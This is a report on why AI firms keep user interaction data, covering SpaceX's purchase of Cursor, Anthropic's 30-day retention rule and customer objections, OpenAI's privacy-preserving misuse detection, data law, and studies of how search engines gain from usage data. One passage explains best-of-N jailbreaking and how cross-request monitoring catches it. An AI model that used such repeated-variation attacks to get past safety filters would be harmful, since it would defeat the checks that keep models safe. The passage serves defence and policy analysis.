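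### Reasons to keep records for years

A firm that wanted data only for its next training run could delete it afterwards, so that purpose alone does not explain the long retention periods. The table separates the reasons firms give from those outsiders can only infer.

| Reason to keep records | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Improving models | Stated by Anthropic, Amazon and GitHub, among others |
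| Safety and detecting misuse | Stated by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Evaluating quality | Stated by Zed, for users who consent |
| Personalisation | Stated by OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Choosing advertisements | Stated by OpenAI |
| Legal obligations | Stated by Meta |
| Using old records with later training methods | Mostly inferred |
| Low cost of storage | Inferred |
| Keeping up with competitors | Inferred |

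Anthropic comes closest to saying that it keeps data because later methods may make use of it. It says that keeping data for five years will better support model development and safety improvements, but does not describe particular uses. Claims of a competitive motive come mostly from observers. Stanford University (2025), for example, describes the six companies as feeding user inputs back into their models "to improve capabilities and win market share". In their privacy policies, companies cite improving capabilities but rarely mention market share.

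Storing text is cheap. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, each taking up 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. That adds up to 10 terabytes a day, or about 18,000 terabytes over five years. At $20 per terabyte per month, close to a normal cloud-storage price, keeping all five years' worth would cost about $4.4 million a year. Coding sessions and images take up more space, but even if the average record were ten times larger, the bill would be about $44 million a year. The big AI firms spend thousands of times as much on data centers.

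At these prices, a firm can rationally keep records it has no plan to use. Suppose storing a collection costs $4 million a year, and the firm sees a 5% chance each year of inventing a training method that would make the collection worth $200 million. The expected gain is $10 million, so the firm should keep the collection even though it will probably be worthless this year. Deletion is also irreversible, while a firm that keeps the collection can still delete it next year.

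GitHub's model for predicting edits, for example, needed the intermediate steps that pull requests leave out. A firm that had kept complete editing sessions before anyone knew how to learn from them could have found those steps in its archive. Keeping data for later is less valuable when the data quickly goes stale.

Firms also have a safety reason to keep records for longer than a training run requires. Someone planning an attack may spread questions over weeks so that no single conversation looks dangerous, and a firm that deletes everything each night cannot connect those questions. The firm can later train on the same records if its terms of service allow it, so outsiders cannot tell from the retention period alone which purpose mattered more to the firm.

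A large archive of private conversations invites theft and legal action, and customers may avoid a firm that has one. These risks add to the cost of storage but are much harder to estimate, and they matter most when the customer is a business.

### What SpaceX paid for when it bought Cursor

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, the code-editor company, which is the largest payment from which we might learn something about interaction data. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, entered the AI business by absorbing xAI in February 2026. In April it agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and work with it to improve models including Grok. It also got an option to buy Cursor later in the year.

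In June, a few days after its shares began trading, SpaceX announced that it would go ahead with its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

SpaceX had already told prospective shareholders that it wanted the data. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company wrote that Cursor's place in developers' daily work "generates valuable developer interaction data", including prompts, cycles of revision and decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX expected this data to improve the training of Grok. It said it wanted coding data in particular because feedback comes quickly and people can verify whether code works.

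Companies can face lawsuits if they mislead investors in such a document, so this statement carries more weight than a remark in a press release, though it is still a forecast. The same passage also lists benefits unrelated to data, including a new channel for selling SpaceX's models to developers and more demand for running them.

When the deal closed, Cursor said that access to SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. Its announcement did not mention customer data. Cursor had reasons to avoid the subject, since many of its customers worry about who sees their code. But it did need computing power. When the two companies first announced their partnership, Cursor said it had been "bottlenecked by compute", as quoted in Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal*.

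Nobody outside the companies can divide the $60 billion precisely among data, revenue, staff and distribution. Some of the figures do narrow the possibilities.

Cursor's revenue was large and growing quickly. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts it at $2 billion a year based on recent sales, which makes the price 30 times revenue. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts it at close to $2.6 billion by June, which lowers the multiple to about 23. Investors pay such multiples for companies they expect to keep growing quickly, whether or not they have useful data.

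Financial investors had also been ready to value Cursor at almost as much as SpaceX did. Its most recent valuation was $27 billion, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*, but it was in talks to raise money at about $50 billion when it made the deal with SpaceX. It planned to raise $2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Unlike SpaceX, which could use Cursor's data to train Grok, those investors could profit from the data only if it made Cursor itself more successful.

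SpaceX therefore paid about $10 billion more than the financial investors' valuation. PitchBook treats this as a premium for the risk in the joint training work. SpaceX may also have been paying for control of the company, a way to sell Grok or data to train it. The data could be worth more than $10 billion to SpaceX, because the other $50 billion includes whatever Cursor's own models gain from the data, and because SpaceX may have been willing to pay more than it did.

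Under the option's terms, SpaceX would have owed Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services if it had decided not to buy. Tech Brew points out that it could then have kept any improvements to Grok from the months of joint work. In June, SpaceX chose to buy the company for $50 billion more than the $10 billion it would otherwise have owed. Ownership gave it a continuing supply of data, but also Cursor's revenue, staff and customers, and prevented a competitor from buying them.

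The decision looks less expensive because of how SpaceX could pay. After it went public, it would have had to pay the $10 billion in cash, but it could buy Cursor with its own shares. Morningstar analysts thought those shares were overvalued, and if they were right, SpaceX gave up less than $60 billion in real value.

SpaceX was also short of AI staff. All of xAI's founding team had left by March, and it had hired two former Cursor executives that month. Morningstar saw the acquisition mainly as a quick way to bring in people who could make Grok better at coding, and as a source of revenue from business customers. A buyer cannot easily separate the data from these people, because they know what the records mean and which training methods have worked.

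Cursor also offered SpaceX a way to reach customers. SpaceX had few business customers for its models, while Cursor's users were professional developers who already chose among models inside its editor. Semafor suggested that SpaceX could earn money both from Cursor's subscriptions and from users who switched to Grok. It also predicted that Cursor's "vast swaths of data" would make SpaceX a strong competitor in coding, but didn't measure how much the data would help.

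Cursor's position before the sale is a reason to doubt that interaction data alone was enough to give it a lasting lead. The company had one of the most popular coding products and could observe how developers responded to several firms' models, but it was losing customers to Claude Code and had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China. The Decoder describes the deal as an exchange of computing power for coding expertise. Cursor's data may have been valuable mainly to a company that could afford to train on it.

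Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX told investors that Anthropic would keep ownership of its models and related data. No AI firm is known to have paid a similar amount for interaction data alone. The price of Cursor was about a thousand times what Google reportedly paid each year for Reddit's data, so SpaceX was probably buying more than data.

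SpaceX did not acquire the right to train on everything that passes through Cursor's editor, because some customers use its Privacy Mode. In the weeks before August, engineers developing an AI agent called Grok Bot found a possible problem with this limit. Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

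Another limit comes from the firms whose models Cursor offers. When a developer uses an OpenAI model in the editor, the record contains both OpenAI's answer and the developer's reaction, which a competitor could use to train its own model. Two weeks after the takeover, OpenAI announced it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and cites earlier breaches by Musk's companies.

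OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December 2026. Its models will stay in the editor, now called Grok Build, under a new agreement that OpenAI says includes stronger protections for how others use its models' outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Concern about outputs was probably not OpenAI's only reason for the original decision, because it had also been fighting Musk in court, where his lawsuit against the company failed in May. But OpenAI was prepared to lose a sales channel it had used for nearly four years, and it came back only with tighter control over what SpaceX could do with its models' outputs.

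## Why business customers and the law limit what firms can keep

OpenAI cut off Cursor because it did not trust a competitor with the records its models would produce. Many companies have a similar worry about AI firms, and some have negotiated zero data retention so they don't have to rely on a supplier's promises. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model that those companies could use only if they gave up this protection.

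### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered either model, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

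The rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' chats. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), written for companies that buy technology, warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with older models.

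Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety and would not train new Claude models on it. It wanted to catch attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Software that checks each request separately has to stop all 300, but if it can search the past month's requests, it can also look for the repetition.

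Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the safety systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. Only approved reviewers had access, their tools prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they opened a conversation. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

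Anthropic was already considering longer retention for safety before the launch, and by 2 April it had completed an internal report on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards.

### Customers who declined the model

The day after the release, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new rule. Microsoft resells Claude through its cloud service but also competes with Anthropic through Copilot. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* said Microsoft was concerned that a flagged conversation could expose customer data or corporate details to a rival.

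The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the foundation did not want to expose its private test questions. If an AI firm trains on such questions, even by accident, they no longer measure what its models can do. The article also says that many businesses declined the model, but gives no number.

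CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were also unable to adopt the models, and that storing proprietary data would violate European privacy law and other rules. The legal claim is too sweeping, since European law does not forbid a supplier from keeping business records for 30 days for security. But retention can create a lot of work for the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a company may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts before another supplier can store their data. Some companies must also follow rules on who may read privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

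### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's new terms

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's report, to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. Without naming Anthropic, it said that customers had been required to let their provider keep sensitive content in order to use some recent models, and that many organisations could not reconcile this with their obligations.

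OpenAI also accepted Anthropic's main technical argument, that some misuse becomes clear only across several interactions. It previewed a system for detecting such misuse, called Private Safety Processing. The system automatically looks for patterns across related requests while the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. If it finds suspected misuse, OpenAI learns the type and severity, but its staff do not see the conversation. The customer can investigate using its own records and decide whether to share them.

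The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule. Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, according to a wire report carried by radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The work therefore began before OpenAI's offer, though the offer may have affected when Anthropic announced the change.

On 1 September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff can review them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

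The table compares the two firms' arrangements. The last two listed for OpenAI are exceptions to its promise. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, after written notice.

| Arrangement | Who stores the records | What the AI firm's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged conversations |
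| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all privacy options on | The customer | No conversations, as a rule |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No conversations |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | No conversations unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for severe risks | OpenAI | Flagged conversations |

OpenAI's promise was therefore less absolute than its announcement suggested. Anthropic's rule applied from the start to everyone who used the model, while OpenAI retains data only from customers it has singled out.

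Customer-held storage may also make some attacks harder to detect. If an attacker uses accounts at five companies, each company's records show only part of the activity, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have to connect the alerts without seeing the conversations behind them. An alert sent to the customer is little use if the customer is the attacker, although both firms still check requests as they arrive.

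### The rule as it stands

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is rolling out in phases. *Anthropic Softens Its Data Retention Policy For Mythos And Fable Model Use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

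Until the new system reaches them, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with zero data retention, but only for internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may be able to offer the same terms to their business customers. The exemption does not cover the Mythos models, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it.

### What the rule cost and what it was for

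Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public, also covers the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points to a discussion of Fable's data retention issues on page 49. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists these issues among the likely reasons for a disappointing third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion.

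He also mentions customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's Opus models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip. In June, a US government export directive also forced Fable 5 offline within three days of its release, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders cannot separate the effect of the retention rule from these other causes.

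Even a small effect would have been expensive. Growth of 45% implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the previous quarter, so if the rule reduced growth by one percentage point, it cost Anthropic about $116 million in three months. Some of the loss may have come from companies that used Claude but did not use it for sensitive work. One customer quoted in Anthropic's September announcement said the new safeguards let it use AI in parts of the business where it previously could not.

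These customers objected even though Anthropic had promised not to train on the data. A clause that allowed training would probably have driven away more of them. This supports the explanation that AI firms exempt business data from training because training on it would lose them too much revenue.

The customers had good reasons to be wary. When a supplier keeps their data, they have to trust it not to train on the data or misuse it in other ways, and hackers could steal the data or a court could demand it. Anthropic had just made its best model unavailable under the zero-retention terms these customers had negotiated, so they could reasonably wonder whether it would weaken its promise on training for a later model. They had no independent audit to rely on, and Anthropic decided what was harmful enough for its staff to read.

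Anthropic also had serious reasons for the rule. It reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including cyberattacks and the theft of business customers' login details. A thief using a customer's account is hard to notice without a record of normal use. Anthropic announced the rule, applied it only to new models and deleted most records after 30 days.

In September, Anthropic denied that it had wanted the data for training and said it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission". The 30-day limit is weak support for the denial, because a firm can train on a record within a month. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is stronger support, because it gives Anthropic the monitoring it asked for while leaving the records with the customer. That would be an odd design for a company that mainly wanted training data. But Anthropic announced it only after customers had objected.

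Retained data can still improve a product without being used to train the main model. Fable 5 passes some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, and its filters sometimes catch harmless ones. According to Forrester, one purpose of the 30-day rule is to reduce these false alarms. If the records help Anthropic correct its filters, customers get better answers without Anthropic training Claude on them, which is a limited form of across-user learning.

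### Why customers fear a supplier that learns from them

A company that lets an AI firm train on its work may help its own competitors. Suppose a bank spends years developing a way to detect a type of fraud, then uses a coding assistant to improve the software. If the assistant's maker trains a shared model on those sessions, the model may suggest parts of the method to another bank. The first bank gets a slightly better assistant in return, but so does every other customer, without having to give up a secret.

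The supplier may also compete with its customer, as Anthropic does with Microsoft. AI firms now compete in mathematical research too, where a dispute over one of the most famous problems shows how hard it can be to establish whether a supplier has learned from a customer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its AI agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement,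 but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

A firm could learn from a researcher by hearing which method looks promising, which can save months of trying other methods and requires no access to the researcher's data. An employee might also read stored prompts, or a later model might train on them if the account's settings allow it. Buckmaster's complaint, as Live Science describes it, is about OpenAI hearing of the work, whereas the denial about prompts concerns what its model could have learned.

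OpenAI can check which records it used for training, but Buckmaster cannot. A similar method would not settle the dispute either, because specialists who know the same earlier papers often have similar ideas. Zero data retention would have narrowed the dispute by leaving OpenAI no stored prompts to read or train on, but people could still have talked about the work.

The customers with the most useful data often have the strongest reasons to withhold it, because an unpublished proof or an unusual fraud-detection method can be valuable as a single record. The data left for training is therefore likely to be less valuable than a random sample of use. AI firms can reasonably reply that most customers have little to fear from training, since one ordinary coding session among millions will probably have no noticeable effect on a model.

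### Legal limits on retention and training

The law also restricts training on consumers' data, although it leaves firms considerable room. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data (information about an identifiable person). Consent is one basis, but a firm can also rely on its "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. The firm must have a lawful and clearly stated interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh the firm's interest.

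People can object to this use of their data. Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as medical details, which people often type into chatbots. Regulators can fine a firm that trains a model unlawfully and, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that firms may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI and that people have an unconditional right to object.

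The GDPR also gives European companies a legal reason to refuse to let AI suppliers train on their data. When a company sends its customers' personal data to an AI supplier, the supplier normally acts as a "processor" and may use the data only on the company's instructions. If the supplier trains its own models on the data, it becomes responsible for that use in its own right, and the company needs a legal basis for sharing the data for that purpose.

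The United States has no equivalent federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that they may break the law if they promise one use of data, then start training on it and tell customers only through a hidden, retroactive change to their policy. The warning does not prevent firms from announcing new terms for future data. Anthropic's 2025 change to its consumer terms was neither hidden nor retroactive, so it avoided the clearest form of the problem.

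In a 2021 settlement, the FTC also made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts. An AI firm that trains on customer data without permission could therefore have to delete the resulting models as well as the data.

Courts can also force a firm to keep more than it wants. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the order "a sweeping and unnecessary demand". According to Dataconomy, it covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero data retention.

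After 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats under the order, but it still had to keep most of what it had already set aside. In January 2026, a judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers and other plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Neither order gave OpenAI new permission to train on the chats, but both showed business customers how a supplier's records can reach people outside the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could reach records in a customer's own storage through a lawsuit against the AI firm.

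### What is left for the loop

If business customers bar training, AI firms can still learn from consumers, individual developers and the companies that opt in. In the two-firm example, this may not reduce the leader's advantage at all. Suppose both firms can train on the same fraction r of their customers' use. The leader then has rs units of data and its rival has r(1 − s). The quality gap is

a·ln(rs/(r(1 − s))) = a·ln(s/(1 − s)).

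The r cancels out. Both products are worse than they would be with all the data, but the gap between them is the same.

The result changes if one firm sells more to businesses than the other. Suppose the leader has 60% of total use but can train on only 40% of it, while its rival has the other 40% and can train on 80%. The leader then has less data despite having more use, with 24 units to the rival's 32. With ab = 0.3, the leader's share falls to 41% in the next round. If both firms could train on everything, it would rise to 62%.

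This calculation treats every record as equally useful. A firm with many consumer users may still learn little about the rare problems that arise in business work. It would have to persuade some companies to share data, or find another way to create similar tasks.

If a customer agrees, a supplier can still learn from that customer's history to serve it better, but how easily the customer can switch depends partly on who stores the history. A bank that keeps its own records can share them with a competing supplier more easily than one whose current supplier holds them, although contracts may restrict the use of one firm's outputs to train another's models.

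Business customers who don't let an AI firm train on their data still pay it, so the firm may pull ahead of its rivals because of that money without having learned anything from those customers' work.

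## What search engines show about the value of more usage data

Researchers have measured several times how much search engines gain from their users' data, whereas AI firms rarely disclose how much their models gain from it. Search engines use a very direct form of across-user learning. They record each query (the words a person types) and which results the person clicks. If most people who type "passport renewal" skip the first link and click the third, the engine can move the third link up for the next person.

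Many studies measure the quality of search results by the click-through rate, usually the share of searches in which the person clicks the top link. This measure is convenient but imperfect, because someone who finds the answer on the results page may not click anything.

To measure how much usage data improves search results, researchers need a change in the amount of data that is unrelated to how hard the query is. Comparing common queries with rare ones isn't enough, because common queries can also be easier to answer. Millions of people type "facebook.com", which any search engine can answer, while few people search for a part for a 1987 tractor, and good pages on that are harder to find. The "facebook.com" query would get better results even if the engine had learned nothing from clicks.

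### When search engines shortened retention

In April 2008 a group of European privacy regulators recommended that search engines keep their logs for less time. Yahoo responded in December by anonymising users' records after 3 months instead of 13. In January 2010 Microsoft cut Bing's retention period from 18 months to 6. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Chiou and Tucker used these changes to test whether losing old data made search results worse.

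The study used weekly figures on where British internet users went after visiting Google, Yahoo or Bing. A person who goes straight from one search page to another probably hasn't found what they wanted. If keeping data for less time made search results worse, this traffic should have risen at the engine that changed its policy, compared with the engines that did not.

Chiou and Tucker found no such rise. The average search site received 0.85% of the clicks leaving an engine. In their shortest comparison, over two months, this figure fell relative to the other engines by 0.05 percentage points after Bing's change and 0.01 points after Yahoo's, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. In April 2011, Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months, which had no detectable effect either.

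The test was more precise for Bing than for Yahoo. At 95% confidence, Bing's result rules out a rise of more than about 0.03 points over those two months. Yahoo's result is compatible with a rise of 0.22 points, about a quarter of the average, so the test could have missed a fairly large decline in Yahoo's quality.

The policies also removed less data than the word "retention" suggests. Microsoft deleted the internet address attached to each query, which made it harder to connect a search to a person. It could still count how often people clicked each link. Neither firm lost any users. The study is therefore better evidence about the value of old personal records than about the value of having more customers. Yahoo's managers evidently valued the old records, because they said they needed them to personalise services and keep up with competitors.

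### Taking data away from a small search engine

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) changed the amount of data directly, working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz also made a browser that recorded its users' searches on any search engine, including Google, so it could learn from how people used its competitors.

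The researchers drew 5,000 queries that German users had typed during one week in April 2020. Cliqz produced results for each query using all its records of past clicks, then using 11 smaller shares of them, down to 0.1%. Its algorithm and index of web pages stayed the same. For 493 of the queries, two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the top five results on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which list.

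For common queries, the ratings stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the ratings were much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for common ones.

Rare queries matter because there are so many of them, as the researchers' breakdown of one week's searches shows.

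| Queries, from most to least common | Average searches per week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

Klein and colleagues count the last two groups as rare. Together, these two groups make up 74% of searches and explain why Cliqz's average rating was well below Google's.

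The researchers call their estimates conservative, partly because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data. Retraining would probably have made the results even worse. But the way Cliqz reduced the data may exaggerate how much a modest cut harms the rarest queries. Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each link by the chosen fraction and rounded down. With half the data, a link with ten clicks kept five, but a link with one click kept none. An engine with half as many users would still have about half of those single clicks.

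It also cannot show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with enough data. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing. Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. One of them, Jens Prüfer, also co-wrote the economic model in which data leads markets towards dominance by one firm.

A Chinese experiment supports the main result. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller search engine that received data from the market leader. They cut off that data for a random group of users, and the click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to a working-paper version quoted by Klein and colleagues.

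### Why common and rare queries give different answers

Suppose a large search engine has ten times as many users as a small one. In a year, the small engine receives a common query 100,000 times and the large one a million times. Either number is enough to determine almost exactly which link people prefer, so the extra 900,000 searches add very little.

Suppose the small engine receives a rarer query once every two years on average, and the large engine receives it five times a year. If the searches arrive at random, the small engine has a 61% chance of going a whole year without seeing the query, while the large engine has less than a 1% chance. The large engine has ten times as much data on both common and rare queries, but the extra data helps it much more on the rare ones.

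More users can therefore keep improving a search engine long after its results for common queries have stopped getting better, because as use grows, more of the rare queries will have been entered a few times.

Researchers studying the same search engine could find that more data is nearly worthless if they look at common queries, but essential if they look at rare ones. An average over all searches can also hide a loss on rare ones, which is another reason to be careful with Chiou and Tucker's result.

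Researchers also define "rare" differently. Klein and colleagues' rare queries came up about once a week among one small group of users, and Google may have received many of them thousands of times. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) found that 38.7% of searches on Bing over a year were for queries that people had searched fewer than 100 times. Bing has far more users than Cliqz had, so the 74% at Cliqz is not the share of searches for which a large engine lacks data.

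### Knowing more about the person searching

A click is more informative if the search engine has other data about the person who made it. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal. If the engine's records show that a person often reads about cars, it can use that person's click to improve results for other car enthusiasts without showing car results to everyone.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found evidence in Yahoo's logs that more data on individual users helped Yahoo learn faster from the searches of all its users. They argue that studies that ignore this effect may underestimate a large firm's advantage.

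An earlier draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), gives detailed figures, although they may differ from those in the final article. The sample contained about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. Schäfer and Sapi looked at queries for which 25% of the first searches ended on the top link. For queries searched 10,000 times during the period, this share rose by about 8 percentage points if Yahoo had longer records of the people searching, and by about 4.8 points if it had shorter ones.

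This seems to conflict with Chiou and Tucker, who found that Yahoo lost nothing noticeable by anonymising its records sooner. But in 2010 Yahoo was still anonymising them after three months, so the histories that helped were probably recent. A person's searches from last month may be useful even if those from a year ago are not. Yahoo also did not assign long and short histories at random, and heavy users' queries may have been easier to improve for other reasons.

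### What Google's data would do for Bing

Cliqz was tiny, so its experience is weak evidence about a large firm competing with a larger one. Allcott and colleagues studied such a firm, Bing, using its internal records. In their model, Bing has about 11% of the US desktop market.

The researchers followed 43,991 queries that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and measured how results improved as more people searched for them. The click-through rate can also change because different people search over time. Someone who looks up a news story on the first day may be more likely to click than someone checking a date a month later. The researchers therefore counted only changes in the click-through rate that they could predict from which page Bing put first.

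Their estimate for the click-through rate r of a query after n earlier searches is

r = α + β·(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where α is the starting rate, β is 0.0056 and θ is about 0.95. If θ were exactly 1, this would be the logarithm from the two-firm example. At Bing's size, the formula implies that a doubling of data adds about 0.6 percentage points.

With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate on the top link would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches. An earlier study by He and colleagues, using logs from two large search engines, found similar gains from additional searches.

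Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment to test whether better results would attract users. In spring 2024, they recruited people in the United States through an online survey panel, had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches, and analyzed the 1,461 who kept it for two months. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing when asked to choose a search engine. Of those offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of them chose to stay with it after the payments ended. Many Google users apparently preferred Google partly because they had not tried Bing.

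For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension made the results worse by reversing the order of the links on each page. These users noticed and rated the results lower, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though the true drop could be as large as 9 points.

The researchers combined these findings to simulate what would happen if Google had to share its search and click data with Bing. Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. Even with fully informed and attentive users, data sharing changed that share by less than half a percentage point. The researchers also estimated that the data feedback loop adds only about 1% to any change in market share. If Bing gained 1,000 users for a reason unrelated to data, the data from those users would attract roughly ten more, compared with 500 more per 1,000 customers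 in the example that introduced the loop.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative. The data estimates come only from new queries, and the experiment covered only desktop computers. Three of them, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation.

These results are compatible with Klein and colleagues' findings. Bing already has enough users that it has seen many of the queries Cliqz lacked, so it has less to gain from Google's data. A new search engine might need that data to become good enough to use, and even then struggle to persuade people to try it.

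### The US case against Google

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google was paying about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Judge Amit Mehta found that these contracts denied rivals the scale they needed to compete, because data from users improves a search engine.

According to his opinion, Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. In one comparison of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing, 93% appeared only in Google's records and 4.8% only in Bing's. This comparison overstates Bing's disadvantage on the average search, because it gives a phrase that one person typed once the same weight as "weather", but it shows how many rare queries Bing never receives.

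The opinion also contains evidence that quality has a limited effect on use. It describes internal Google research suggesting that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

In September 2025 Mehta decided what Google had to do about the violation. He prohibited exclusive contracts, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement. He also ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some data from its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data.

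To qualify, a company must meet data-security standards, accept audits, show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. The maker of an AI chatbot can qualify. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since the head of ChatGPT had testified that Google turned down OpenAI's request for access to search technology.

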